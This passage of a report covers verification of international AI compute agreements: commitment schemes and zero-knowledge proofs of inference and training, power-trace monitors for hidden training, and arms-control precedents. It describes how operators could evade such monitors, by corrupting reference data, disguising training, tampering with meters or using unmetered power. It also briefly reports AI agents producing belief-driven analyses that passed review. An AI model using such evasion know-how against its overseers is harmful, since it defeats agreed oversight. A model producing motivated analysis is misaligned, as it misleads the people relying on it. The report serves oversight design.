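2. The meter numbers each reading, commits to it and signs the commitment. It gives the household the reading itself and the random number needed to open the commitment.
3. The household calculates its bill on any device it trusts. It sends the supplier the total, the signed commitments and a proof that it applied the price list correctly.
4. The supplier checks the signatures and the proof, and uses the numbering to make sure that no reading is missing.

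The commitments are not ordinary hashes, because the supplier has to be able to add them up without opening them. A standard commitment of this kind to a reading *x*, with random number *r*, is *C* = *g<sup>x</sup>h<sup>r</sup>*, where *g* and *h* are public numbers. (Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a very large number, so nobody can work back from *C* to *x*.)

Suppose the meter records 2, 5 and 1 units at prices of 10, 30 and 10 pence, with random numbers 7, 4 and 9. The bill is 180 pence. The household sends that figure along with 280, the sum of the random numbers weighted by the same prices. The supplier then checks that

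*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>10</sup> × *C*<sub>2</sub><sup>30</sup> × *C*<sub>3</sub><sup>10</sup> = *g*<sup>180</sup>*h*<sup>280</sup>

A household that claimed to owe only 150 pence would need a different number in place of 280, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. The supplier learns nothing about the three readings except the total.

A tariff this simple needs no further proof. According to OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014), one processor core could handle such bills for the whole United Kingdom in 12 days, and the meter's share of the work can run on an 8-bit chip. More complicated rules, such as a price that changes above a certain level of use, generally require a full zero-knowledge proof.

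### The same construction for a datacenter

In a datacenter, the operator would take the household's place and a rival government the supplier's. Suppose an agreement banned large training runs, and both sides had accepted the test by Kimpson and colleagues that searches a power trace for a training-like cycle. A hypothetical system could then work like this:

1. A sealed meter on the supply cables takes 20 readings a second. It adds a sequence number, a timestamp and a random number to each.
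2. Every five minutes the meter puts its 6,000 readings into a hash tree and signs the top hash. This has the same effect as signing every reading, but the proof doesn't have to cover 1.7 million signatures a day.
3. The operator keeps the readings and immediately sends the signed hash to every party. At about 100 bytes each, the day's 288 signed hashes fill less than 30 kilobytes.
4. At the end of the day the operator runs the agreed test on the readings. It publishes the answer, "no training found", with a proof that it holds readings which match the signed hashes and that the test gives this answer when applied to them.
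5. Each government checks the signatures, the numbering and the proof.

For the fourth step, the operator's software breaks the test into a long list of small equations, such as "this number is the product of those two", and commits to every number in them. The verifier needs to know that all the equations hold, without seeing the numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 equations, and let *e*<sub>0</sub> to *e*<sub>999</sub> be their errors, each of which is zero if its equation holds. Now consider

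*E*(*z*) = *e*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sub>1</sub>*z* + *e*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sup>2</sup> + … + *e*<sub>999</sub>*z*<sup>999</sup>

*E* is zero for every *z* if all the equations hold, but for at most 999 values of *z* if any equation fails. If the verifier picks *z* at random from about 2<sup>61</sup> values after the operator has committed, the probability of missing a false answer is therefore at most 999/2<sup>61</sup>, or about 4 in 10<sup>16</sup>. One random check covers the whole list, and extra random numbers mask the few values that the operator has to reveal. In practice, the operator's software usually derives *z* by hashing the commitments, so no verifier has to send it and every government can check the same published proof.

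The test takes little computation. Each five-minute window needs about half a million multiplications to measure 23 frequencies in 36 frames of 320 readings, so a day needs about 150 million. A language model that uses 17 billion weights per token needs about a hundred times that many to produce one token. Proving that the readings match the hashes would probably take more computation than proving the test, but computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

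A large site would have several meters, and several companies might share the supply that one meter measures. Rial, Danezis and Kohlweiss later extended the household model to both situations.

### What the parties still have to trust

The proof removes the recipient's doubt about whether the operator applied the agreed filter correctly. Both sides still depend on the following:

1. **The sensor.** This test compares each frequency with the median, so a meter that read 25% too low all day would not change the answer. A meter that secretly averaged its readings over a full second would erase most of the cycle. The operator could then produce a valid proof of "no training found" for a site that was training.
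2. **The key.** Anyone who extracts the meter's private key can sign invented readings, and a proof based on them will pass.
3. **The placement.** Power that reaches the chips through an unmetered cable never enters the calculation.
4. **The completeness of the record.** The numbering exposes a gap but doesn't explain it. The parties need a rule for days when the meter is broken, or "broken" will become a convenient answer.
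5. **The choice of test.** A valid proof cannot make a weak test stronger.

The household scheme also depends on equipment, because Microsoft (2016) relies on tamper-evident hardware, not on the proof, to ensure that the signed readings are correct.

The operator also has to worry about the meter. In Rial and Danezis's basic scheme, the readings stay private only if the meter and the supplier do not collude, which is hard to assume when a rival government helped build the meter. A datacenter would need one of their other versions, which protect privacy even if the meter has been rigged to leak what it measures.

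### Proving which model gave an answer

Operators could also prove statements about the AI computation, rather than about the electricity it used. In November 2026 Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare released FlashProve, a prototype for proving that a particular model produced a particular reply, without revealing the model's weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions checking compliance with AI pacing rules as a possible use.

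The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. It can then prove individual replies in batches after sending them. The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the main figures. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 21 seconds on a single thread.

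Proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* found that an older system, zkLLM, used 249 to 341 times the resources needed to run a model with 7 billion weights without proofs. The two baselines differ, and FlashProve's was software built for fast serving, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

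A provider that proved every reply would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. A verifier could instead check a sample, as long as the provider had committed to all its replies before learning which ones it would have to prove. As with false segments in a training run, 300 random checks would probably expose a provider that used a different model for 1% of its replies. One H100 could prove 300 replies of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, and a single processor thread could check the proofs in under two hours. That workload is manageable, but FlashProve's limit is 1,024 tokens (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*), and many real exchanges are much longer.

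Each government would want to write its own program for checking the proofs. FlashProve comes with two checking programs, a fast one for daily use and a slow one in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean program accepts only statements that the security proof covers, and the two programs agreed on every test proof. However, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe exactly the same system, so somebody still has to compare them.

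A more basic difficulty is that FlashProve and similar systems prove an integer version of the model, because proof systems handle whole numbers much more easily than rounded fractions, which the software that serves customers uses. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions can give different outputs on long texts, or when two possible next words are almost equally likely. When this happens, an honest provider can't prove the reply it sent. The failure can also leak information, because it depends on numbers inside the model that are supposed to stay hidden.

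Song's alternative commits to the numbers that the serving software really produced, then checks a random sample of the computation with an allowance for rounding. By default it makes 105 checks of each kind. If half of the computation is wrong, 105 checks all miss it with a probability of 2<sup>−105</sup>. The number has to be that small because an operator could generate many proofs in private and publish only one that passes. Even 2<sup>64</sup> attempts would succeed with a probability of at most

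2<sup>64</sup> × 2<sup>−105</sup> = 2<sup>−41</sup>

At this default setting, though, the system guarantees nothing if slightly less than half of the computation is wrong. Reducing the threshold to a tenth takes 691 checks of each kind and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The default may satisfy a customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model, but probably not a government checking for forbidden work. The system is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

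Other researchers give up some secrecy to reduce computation. *Sable* (2026) proves a model's inference bit for bit, but its developers have not yet built the mode that would hide the weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the operator records the steps of a computation in a hash tree and opens a few entries chosen at random. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the verifier sees the opened entries.

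### Proofs of training are further behind

To prove a training run, an operator has to prove every step, including the calculation of each weight adjustment. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step on an image-recognition network. The paper concludes that proving every step is impractical for large language models with current techniques.

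Fine-tuning is easier to prove because it can leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) takes this approach. At the faster of the reported rates, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about two days. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in a fifth of a second.

zkLLMPoT is called a "proof of training", but it proves something narrower. The developer commits to a finished checkpoint, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the checkpoint gets on them. The cost doesn't depend on how long the training took. A verifier could use such a proof to enforce a rule about dangerous abilities, since the developer can't change the model after seeing the test. It would be useless for enforcing a cap on computation, because a model's score doesn't show how many operations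 went into training it. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which an operator might want to keep secret.

| System | What the operator proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | Image-recognition network | About 15 minutes |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | Language model | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, measured in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* | Fine-tuning on 64 tokens | 13 billion weights | 44.7 seconds |
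| zkLLMPoT | A finished checkpoint's score | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds, for the operations covered |

Nobody has shown that pretraining could be proved with as little extra computation as FlashProve needs for inference. Even at 72 times the original computation, proving the main phase of Olmo 3's training would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or nearly eight years on 1,024 H100s. If the operator instead divided the run into 100,000 segments and had to prove only a sample of 300, the extra computation would be about 22% of the original run. Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" that could replace the sealed clusters if the proofs mature enough.

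### Correct answers about the wrong computation

A proof shows that someone did a computation correctly on certain inputs, but not that the inputs were true or that nothing else was run. Song says the proved statement is about possessing a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what".

One use that Razzaq lists for FlashProve is letting regulators confirm that hardware is serving inference. However, the operator could supply a valid proof for every reply while using other chips at the site to train a forbidden model. As with signed telemetry, the verifier would need another way to count the chips, and would then have to estimate how much of their activity the proven replies account for.

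Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into checking that chips do only permitted inference. Such checks could support a coordinated pause on training. They could use either zero-knowledge proofs or repeated computation, but in both cases the verifier also has to account for undeclared computation. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is arguably harder, but would let some training continue. The warning is timely because proofs of inference are close to usable and proofs of pretraining are not, so negotiators could choose a ban on training mainly because they know how to check it.

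### Tests that nobody agreed in advance

A government that holds the raw readings can run new tests on old data without telling anyone. If it holds only signed hashes, it can check the agreed test as often as it likes, but it has to ask the operator to try a different one.

Rial and Danezis designed their meter so that households could later prove calculations that nobody had foreseen, using the signed readings they already had. A datacenter operator could do the same if it were willing and had kept its readings. But it would have to see the test to run it, so a government couldn't keep its best classifier secret, as it could if the operator shared its telemetry. The operator couldn't change last month's readings to suit the test, because it would already have committed to them, but it could plan next month's work around the test.

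A government also needs some idea of what to ask. In the earlier example of the faulty meter, anyone who saw the readings 60, 60, 100, 60 would question the third. A proof that the highest and lowest readings differed by 40 would be correct, but it would not give anyone a reason to check the meter.

In return, the operator gets protection that it couldn't have with raw data, because a rival that stores hashes and proofs has very little to reanalyse when its methods improve. Razzaq reports that FlashProve's proofs rely on hash functions, and that Anthropic expects these to resist quantum computers as well.

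Each new question weakens that protection. In the household example, the supplier could ask for the same three readings to be billed under three suitably different price lists. It would then have three equations with three unknowns and could solve for the readings. An operator would therefore want a firm limit on extra tests, and a government would have to save them for when other evidence had already made it suspicious.

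## What outside analysts need besides the data

Even with the full readings, a government needs trained staff to devise a test and enough computing capacity to run it. Its analysts must also know how the instruments respond, what equipment is at the site and what permitted work looks like there. The test-ban treaty entitles every party to the recordings, but many parties still lack some of the staff, computing capacity or knowledge needed to analyze them.

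### Members without analysts

In 2022, 25 years after the treaty opened for signature, about a quarter of its signatories lacked a secure account for downloading data, a national data centre or both, according to CTBTO (2023). That year the organization launched the National Data Centres-for-All programme. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes training for analysts and equipment for the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that by the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or revived data centres and 19 had received equipment.

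Many states still don't use the data. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) counts about 2,000 authorized users in 153 states and another 34 states with no access. It also lists no figure for the states that have access but, according to the document, make limited use of it. Some of these governments may have other priorities. Still, the CTBTO gives away its analysis software and has trained more than 12,700 data-centre staff and station operators since 1999, so a legal right to the data is not enough to get every state to use it.

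Trained analysts need practice too. Since 2007, Germany's geological institute, BGR, has organized exercises in which national centres analyse the same simulated violation. *Scenario details of NPE 2012* traces the idea to a workshop in Kyiv in 2006. *The challenging multi-technology scenario of the NPE 2024* reports that an unusually low sampling rate in the 2024 exercise caused some confusion when analysts tried to locate the event and measure its size.

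The United States and China both have plenty of experts who could check compliance with an AI agreement between them. Other countries would also want to know whether the two were complying, but those without their own analysts would have to believe whichever government or agency they trusted more.

### Calibration and knowledge of the site

Operators calibrate the test-ban network's seismic stations every year, and national centres can use the CTBTO's calibration software themselves. Knowledge of a particular place can add a great deal to this. CTBTO (2026) puts the smallest nuclear explosion that its network can currently identify at about 500 tonnes of TNT. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites an estimate that recordings of past events at known test sites could help the network detect underground explosions of a few tons or less. (Detecting an explosion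 is easier than showing what caused it, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

Governments can also create reference events. On 30 September 2026, the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

An analyst of datacenter power would need to know about the site's equipment, because a new cooling system or battery could otherwise look like a change in the computing. The analyst would also need recordings of the site's power use during permitted work.

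### A monitor that learns only permitted work

Earlier power studies trained classifiers on examples of both AI training and other workloads, and the classifiers did worst against some disguises missing from those examples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a monitor that is trained only on the workloads the operator has declared and flags everything else.

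Kimpson clamped a probe around a supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The declared work consisted of generating text, processing prompts and idling. At other times the chip trained a model openly or under one of five disguises, or did work unrelated to AI. The monitor works in four steps:

1. It cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 quantities from each, adapted from those that Gargiulo and Kulp used.
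2. It builds 500 decision trees from windows of declared work, splitting the windows at random values until each stands alone. An unusual window separates from the rest after few splits and therefore gets a high score.
3. It scores separate recordings of declared work and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of those windows exceed.
4. In use, it scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

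The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of windows of prohibited training, including training under all five disguises, though it had learned from no examples of prohibited training or the disguises. On a separate test day, it found all 188 scored episodes of training hidden in declared inference. The episodes lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, measured on 141 episodes because an alarm was already on when the other 47 began. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm.

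These are the best detection results so far from electrical measurements, but the test was easier than monitoring a treaty would be. Kimpson used one GPU and a model with only 168 million weights. The disguises were not adapted to the monitor, and they did not include the one that had most reduced detection in earlier studies. The 99.9% figure comes from recordings made while the method was in development, and only the test-day results come from fresh data.

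An alarm is also weaker evidence of training than one from a classifier built to detect training, because it shows only that the chip did something unlike its declared work. That might be a scientific calculation that somebody forgot to declare. On undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

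### Loud and silent failures

The monitor's reference consists of recordings of declared work. Some are used to model normal activity, and the rest to set the alarm threshold. If the reference is incomplete, the monitor usually raises so many false alarms that it is useless, though the fault is obvious. When Kimpson used a reference that contained only text generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle.

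Kimpson added idle time to the recordings that set the threshold, but not to those from which the monitor learns what is normal. The monitor therefore gave idle windows high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. In the tests of disguised work, no training window scored that high any more, so the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared work, so its output looked just like that of a working monitor on a compliant site.

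The reference can become corrupted without anyone cheating, but an operator could also corrupt it deliberately by including training activity in it. Kimpson found that a small amount was enough to hide one disguised run completely.

A verifier can test for a silent failure by running known training. The working monitor flagged 100% of open training, and the silent one flagged 0.17%. A smaller rise in the threshold is harder to discover, because the monitor may still catch open training while missing disguised training. The known training therefore has to resemble the work an operator might hide. Testing requires examples of disguised training even if the monitor can learn without them.

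One recording session is not enough either. In a rougher check, a reference taken from about four minutes of text generation flagged 11% of the rest of its own run and 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

The measuring instrument also affects the reference. Kimpson's digitizer had no filter to remove very fast changes before sampling, so a ripple at 120 kHz would appear in the record as one at about 80 kHz. For an idle chip, which draws little current, these false signals could have up to 13 times as much variation as the real signal in the recorded range. A second government using a different meter might therefore get a different reference from the same chip.

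The operator is a trusted intermediary even when every reading is raw, because it controls what the chip does while the verifier records the reference. Two governments could receive identical, unfiltered recordings, analyse them with their own software and both be wrong because they had accepted the same corrupted reference.

Inspectors could watch the reference being made, but they would still have to know what the chip was really running, which is what the monitoring is meant to establish. This would be easier to check for a few supervised hours than for a year. Baker and colleagues suggest recording the reference on the verifier's own chips instead. That would remove the operator's control, but Kimpson tested only one chip, so it is unknown whether the monitor would work with a reference from another. Seismologists have less of this difficulty because earthquakes give them examples that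 no government controls.

The operator has reasons to withhold reference data. It would have to supply labelled recordings of every model it serves, and the labels would make it easier for a rival to learn which patterns belong to which model design.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

One alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable for a single chip. If a site had a monitor on each of 100,000 GPUs, the same rate would give

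100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,400 false alarms an hour

If each took ten minutes to investigate, about 1,900 people would have to be at work at any moment, day and night.

The estimate rests on a single alarm, so the true rate could be very different. If alarms occur independently, one alarm in that time is consistent with a rate of about 290 to 63,000 an hour at such a site (a 95% interval). The mix of work matters too. The alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling, and monitoring covered only 28 minutes of text generation, with no alarms. Kimpson calculates that the rate for text generation could still be as high as 6.3 alarms an hour for each chip. At a busy site of this size, that would be 630,000 an hour.

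Combining the alarms would help a great deal. At 11,400 alarms an hour, an honest site would produce about 190 in an average minute, and if the alarms were independent, that count would usually vary by about 14 either way (√190). A hidden run on 4,000 chips would add thousands within seconds. A verifier that acted only when a minute produced more than 300 alarms would catch the run and almost never act against an honest site.

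Alarms in a datacenter would not be independent, because a software update could change the work of every chip at once and set off 100,000 alarms. A rule that requires hundreds of alarms also misses small runs. Somebody has to decide how many alarms matter and which to investigate, and if a program at the site decides, the recipients have to trust it.

Governments could make the choice themselves if they received the readings, but the volume of data is very large. At two bytes a reading, Kimpson's probe produces about 34.5 gigabytes a day from one GPU, about as much as the entire test-ban network carries in a day. A site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 3.5 petabytes a day.

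The site could send only the 25 quantities for each window, which would reduce the total to about 860 gigabytes a day at four bytes a number. Many governments could store that. But Gargiulo and Kulp chose quantities of this kind to separate training from inference, and an analyst with a different idea might need detail that they leave out.

### The same readings, different conclusions

Kimpson's recordings also provide a direct example of methods that disagree. Gargiulo and Kulp had designed two classifiers, one of which also learned from disguised training. Kimpson rebuilt both and applied them to the new recordings. The ordinary version wrongly labelled 2.4% of prompt processing as training, while the hardened version labelled all of it as training. For one disguised run, the ordinary version caught nothing and the hardened version caught every window. Two governments that had each chosen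 one of these classifiers would have disagreed about both an honest operator and a dishonest one. (Differences between the two sets of measuring equipment may explain part of this.)

Even governments that agree on the method can disagree about an alarm. Suppose a test raises an alarm on 99% of days with hidden training and 1% of days without. One government believed beforehand that the site hid training on one day in ten, and the other believed one day in 1,000. After an alarm, the probability of hidden training is

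0.1 × 0.99 / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 92% for the first government

0.001 × 0.99 / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9% for the second

Neither has made a mistake. If a second, independent test with the same error rates also raised an alarm, the figures would rise to 99.9% and 91%. Good evidence can therefore overcome different starting beliefs, but only if the tests don't fail for the same reason.

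Governments also weigh errors differently. One that considers a missed violation ten times as harmful as a false accusation should act once the probability of a violation passes 1/11, or about 9%, while one that considers a false accusation ten times as harmful should wait until it passes about 91%.

Experience in other fields suggests that analysts would often disagree. According to Goethe University Frankfurt, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses of 100 published studies for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, a project led by Balázs Aczél and Barnabás Szászi. They had the same data and the same question as the original researchers, but only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a set tolerance. Analysts of power readings would probably agree more often, because questions about society are vaguer than the question of whether a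 chip was training.

AI could make up for a shortage of analysts, but it would not end their disagreements. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 AI agents tested six hypotheses on the same stock-market data and disagreed with one another roughly as much as human teams had.

Motives are harder to deal with. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents given personas with different beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data, in line with those beliefs. Of their reports, 86% passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% satisfied a majority of human experts. A government that wanted to accuse a rival or excuse an ally could use AI to produce a respectable analysis cheaply.

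Such disputes also occur in seismology. Liang reports that the United States calls a small seismic event in June 2020 a Chinese nuclear test, that China denies this, and that the CTBTO and the Norwegian institute NORSAR say they cannot establish the cause.

### What shared methods could settle

Open data can at least show where a disagreement comes from. Kimpson could compare the two classifiers because Gargiulo and Kulp had published their recordings. Kimpson has also published the new recordings and code. If two governments disagree about a site, they can run both methods on the same public recordings, where everyone knows what the chip was doing. They may find a software error, or that one method confuses prompt processing with training.

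The CTBTO's free software serves a similar purpose by giving every national centre the same starting point. The centres can also use it to combine the network's data with recordings from their own stations. Governments would do well to run a program of their own alongside the shared one, in case the shared one contains an error.

For AI, the most useful public collection would cover many chips, sites and kinds of permitted work, recorded while several governments watched. It would have to grow as operators introduced new chips and models. Analysts could use it to measure how often a method fails on known work, but not to determine how likely a particular government is to cheat or how much suspicion justifies an accusation. An operator could also use the collection to practise avoiding detection.

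Blind tests would reduce that last problem. Each government could make some recordings privately, publish a hash of the correct answers and ask the others to analyse the recordings, much as seismologists do with simulated violations. To guard against biased analysis, each government could also publish a hash of its classifier and threshold before the readings arrived, which would reveal nothing about the test to the operator. In a dispute, it could then release the files to prove that it had not changed its method to get the answer it wanted.

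## Records designed to be shared whole

A government can also keep secrets out of a shared record by limiting what the instrument can detect. If a sensor can't capture what the host needs to hide, all its data can be shared with every party. Nobody has to filter the data afterwards, and nobody holds a more detailed version that could leak. However, a government that later develops a new suspicion can't get details that no instrument recorded.

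### Photographs with a cap on sharpness

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. Moscow refused, saying the flights would be used for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. The Treaty on Open Skies revived the idea after the Cold War and took effect in 2002. It let unarmed aircraft fly over every member's entire territory.

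The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits ground resolution, the smallest gap at which two objects still appear separate. The limit is 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and three metres for radar. Resolution depends on height as well as the camera, since the same lens at half the height can separate objects half as far apart. Each sensor therefore has a minimum height, and the host can forbid its use if the aircraft has to fly below it.

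Other rules keep the crew from collecting extra data. Covers block the sensors on the way to and from the host's territory, and the crew can remove the covers only from outside the aircraft. The aircraft may not record other electronic signals or transmit its data in flight. After landing, both sides watch the film go into sealed containers. The laboratory develops the film along with a test strip of 21 shades of grey, so that both sides can check the processing. The host gets a copy of the images, and any other member can request one. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) observes that this put members with weak intelligence services on a more equal footing.

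The host also gets 72 hours' notice, which is enough time to suspend sensitive activities, as the Congressional Research Service (2016) points out. An AI developer monitored by a power meter that runs all year would not have that opportunity.

The treaty lost its two most important members in disputes over access and over who received the images. The United States accused Russia of obstructing flights over Kaliningrad and of using the treaty to target critical infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), and left in November 2020. Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass images of its territory to the United States. Sixteen European members rejected its deadline, and Russia left in December 2021. The other 32 members pledged to continue, but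 almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus.

An AI agreement that gave every member the same data would face a similar problem if a member left, because that state would keep its old copies and might get new ones from its allies.

### Missile telemetry with instructions for reading it

A missile on a test flight radios measurements, called telemetry, to its engineers. Foreign antennas can pick up the broadcast, but encryption makes it useless to them. The 1979 SALT II agreement banned encryption that impeded verification but did not specify which data verification needed. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* explains that this left the testing state to decide what was needed.

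START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, was far more specific. Under the US State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* (2002), the testing state had 65 days to hand over:

- tapes of everything the missile had broadcast;
- a description of the data format, down to the order of the bits;
- the factors for converting the numbers into acceleration and into the times at which the missile dropped its stages and released its reentry vehicles (the parts that carry warheads);
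- a profile of the acceleration, with at least five values a second, each precise to a tenth of a metre per second squared.

The testing state also had to provide training on request and let the other side buy playback equipment. If a tape was incomplete or unreadable, the recipient could complain, and the testing state had to provide an explanation or a new copy within 45 days. Since the missile had broadcast the same measurements openly, the recipient could compare the tapes with its own recordings of the broadcast.

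A simple example shows what analysts could learn. Suppose the last stage accelerates at 2.0 metres per second squared before it releases a reentry vehicle and at 2.5 afterwards, with the same thrust. Acceleration is thrust divided by mass, so the stage has lost

1 − 2.0/2.5 = 20% of its mass

(This ignores the fuel burned in between.) Such calculations, together with the number of releases, helped each side check the limits on missiles' warheads and on the weight missiles could carry.

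The negotiators protected warhead design by treating the parts of the missile differently. The testing state did not have to explain the format of data from the reentry vehicle. It could encrypt only data about the front section after that section had separated, and only in tests of retired missile types and in up to two tests a year of one current type. The recipient got names and conversion factors only for the quantities needed for verification. The rules also barred the recipient from publishing the data, as the US State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* shows.

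START ran for 15 years, and most analysts agree that the telemetry exchange gave both countries a better understanding of each other's missiles. Its successor, New START, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year on each side. Russia had argued that the old rule was unfair because Russia was testing new missiles while the United States was testing old ones. The annex published by the US Department of Defense let a state encrypt the telemetry from any launch it did not intend to share. US Defense Secretary Robert Gates said that the United States did not need the telemetry to verify the new treaty, which no longer limited the weight a missile could carry.

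Russia stopped sharing telemetry in 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*, 2026). Russia's complaint could easily recur with AI, because if two countries shared the same records, the one with the more advanced methods would give away more.

### A measurement with no secret in it

An information barrier takes a secret measurement and hides it. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. It compares a warhead with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

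Neutrons pass through the warhead and strike an array of detectors. The pattern of counts would normally reveal the design, so the host secretly loads each detector with counts beforehand. Suppose a detector would count 1,000 neutrons with nothing in the way and 400 with the reference warhead in place. The host loads it with 600. A matching warhead adds 400, so the total is 1,000, as it is at every other detector. If someone has removed material and 520 neutrons get through, the total is 1,120. That excess of 120 is well above the random variation, which is usually about √1,000 ≈ 32.

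The variation in the counts could reveal the secret. If the host put exactly 600 counts in the detector, only the 400 from the warhead would vary, typically by √400 = 20. An inspector who saw many totals could work back from 20 to 400. The host therefore uses neutrons to load the detectors too, so that the 600 also varies. Because variances add, the total then typically varies by √(400 + 600) ≈ 32, whatever the warhead looks like.

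A host could still load a detector to match a fake warhead. To prevent this, the inspector randomly assigns one set of loaded detectors to the reference and the other to the inspected warhead. A host with one fake and one matching set would go undetected about half the time. After ten rounds with fresh sets, the chance of going undetected every time is about 1 in 1,000.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) used calculations to show that the method could detect the removal of material. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) then tested it on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes. When the inspected pattern matched the reference, the seven detectors showed only random variation around the expected total. Three of the four altered patterns stood out clearly. The fourth, in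 which one aluminium cube replaced a steel one, gave a result that chance alone would produce 1.3% of the time.

The experiment used no nuclear material, and a real inspection would need a genuine reference warhead. The host must follow the procedure to keep its secrets safe, because an incorrect load can leave part of the pattern visible. The method was meant for agreements that counted warheads in storage or on their way to dismantlement, but no such agreement exists.

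Inspectors may study every number this method produces, but the numbers reveal only whether two objects match. An Open Skies photograph contains far more information, including things nobody thought to look for.

A hypothetical AI version might compare two identical racks of chips. One would run the declared work under supervision, and a meter would record only the difference between its power draw and that of the inspected rack. If both did the same work at the same moment, the difference would be close to zero and reveal little about the model. But the operator would have to load the model's weights onto the supervised rack. Chips of the same type also differ by a few per cent in energy use, so some undeclared work could go undetected.

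### What an AI agreement could share

Satellite images are the easiest record to share because a state needs nobody's permission to take them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect commercial satellites to show specialized cooling units, and infrared images to show the heat from chips. Epoch AI, a research group, already publishes estimates of the capacity of large datacenters, based on satellite images, permits and company statements.

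A site's cooling equipment indicates roughly how much power the site can use. If the equipment could remove 140 megawatts of heat, and each chip with its share of the other equipment used 1.4 kilowatts, the site could run 100,000 chips. At 1.2 to 1.8 kilowatts per chip, the range would be about 78,000 to 117,000 chips. An outsider could use this estimate to find a large undeclared site or check whether a declared one is about the right size. Images taken hours apart can't show whether the chips are training a model.

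An AI agreement could make satellites more useful by requiring operators to leave cooling equipment in view, much as both START treaties banned concealment that impeded the other side's satellites. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for monitoring nuclear forces by satellite while inspections are politically implausible.

Chip counts give a firmer limit on computation. A chip that performs at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can do about 3.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> in a year. So a site with fewer than about 3,200 such chips can't complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations within a year, however its owner uses them. With a list of chips, inspectors could rule out such a run at many small sites without looking at the work done there.

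New START offers a model for such a list. It required a shared database with the serial number and location of every missile, and inspectors could read the numbers on missiles they chose. A similar check on chips would need only a small sample. If 10% of the chips at a site were missing from the list, 30 random checks would find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup> ≈ 96%, provided inspectors could reach every room. Critics of New START objected that Russia supplied its own list, so the United States could not be sure that every number was unique. Under the original START, inspectors at factory gates had made their own count of new mobile missiles, and inspectors might do the same at chip factories.

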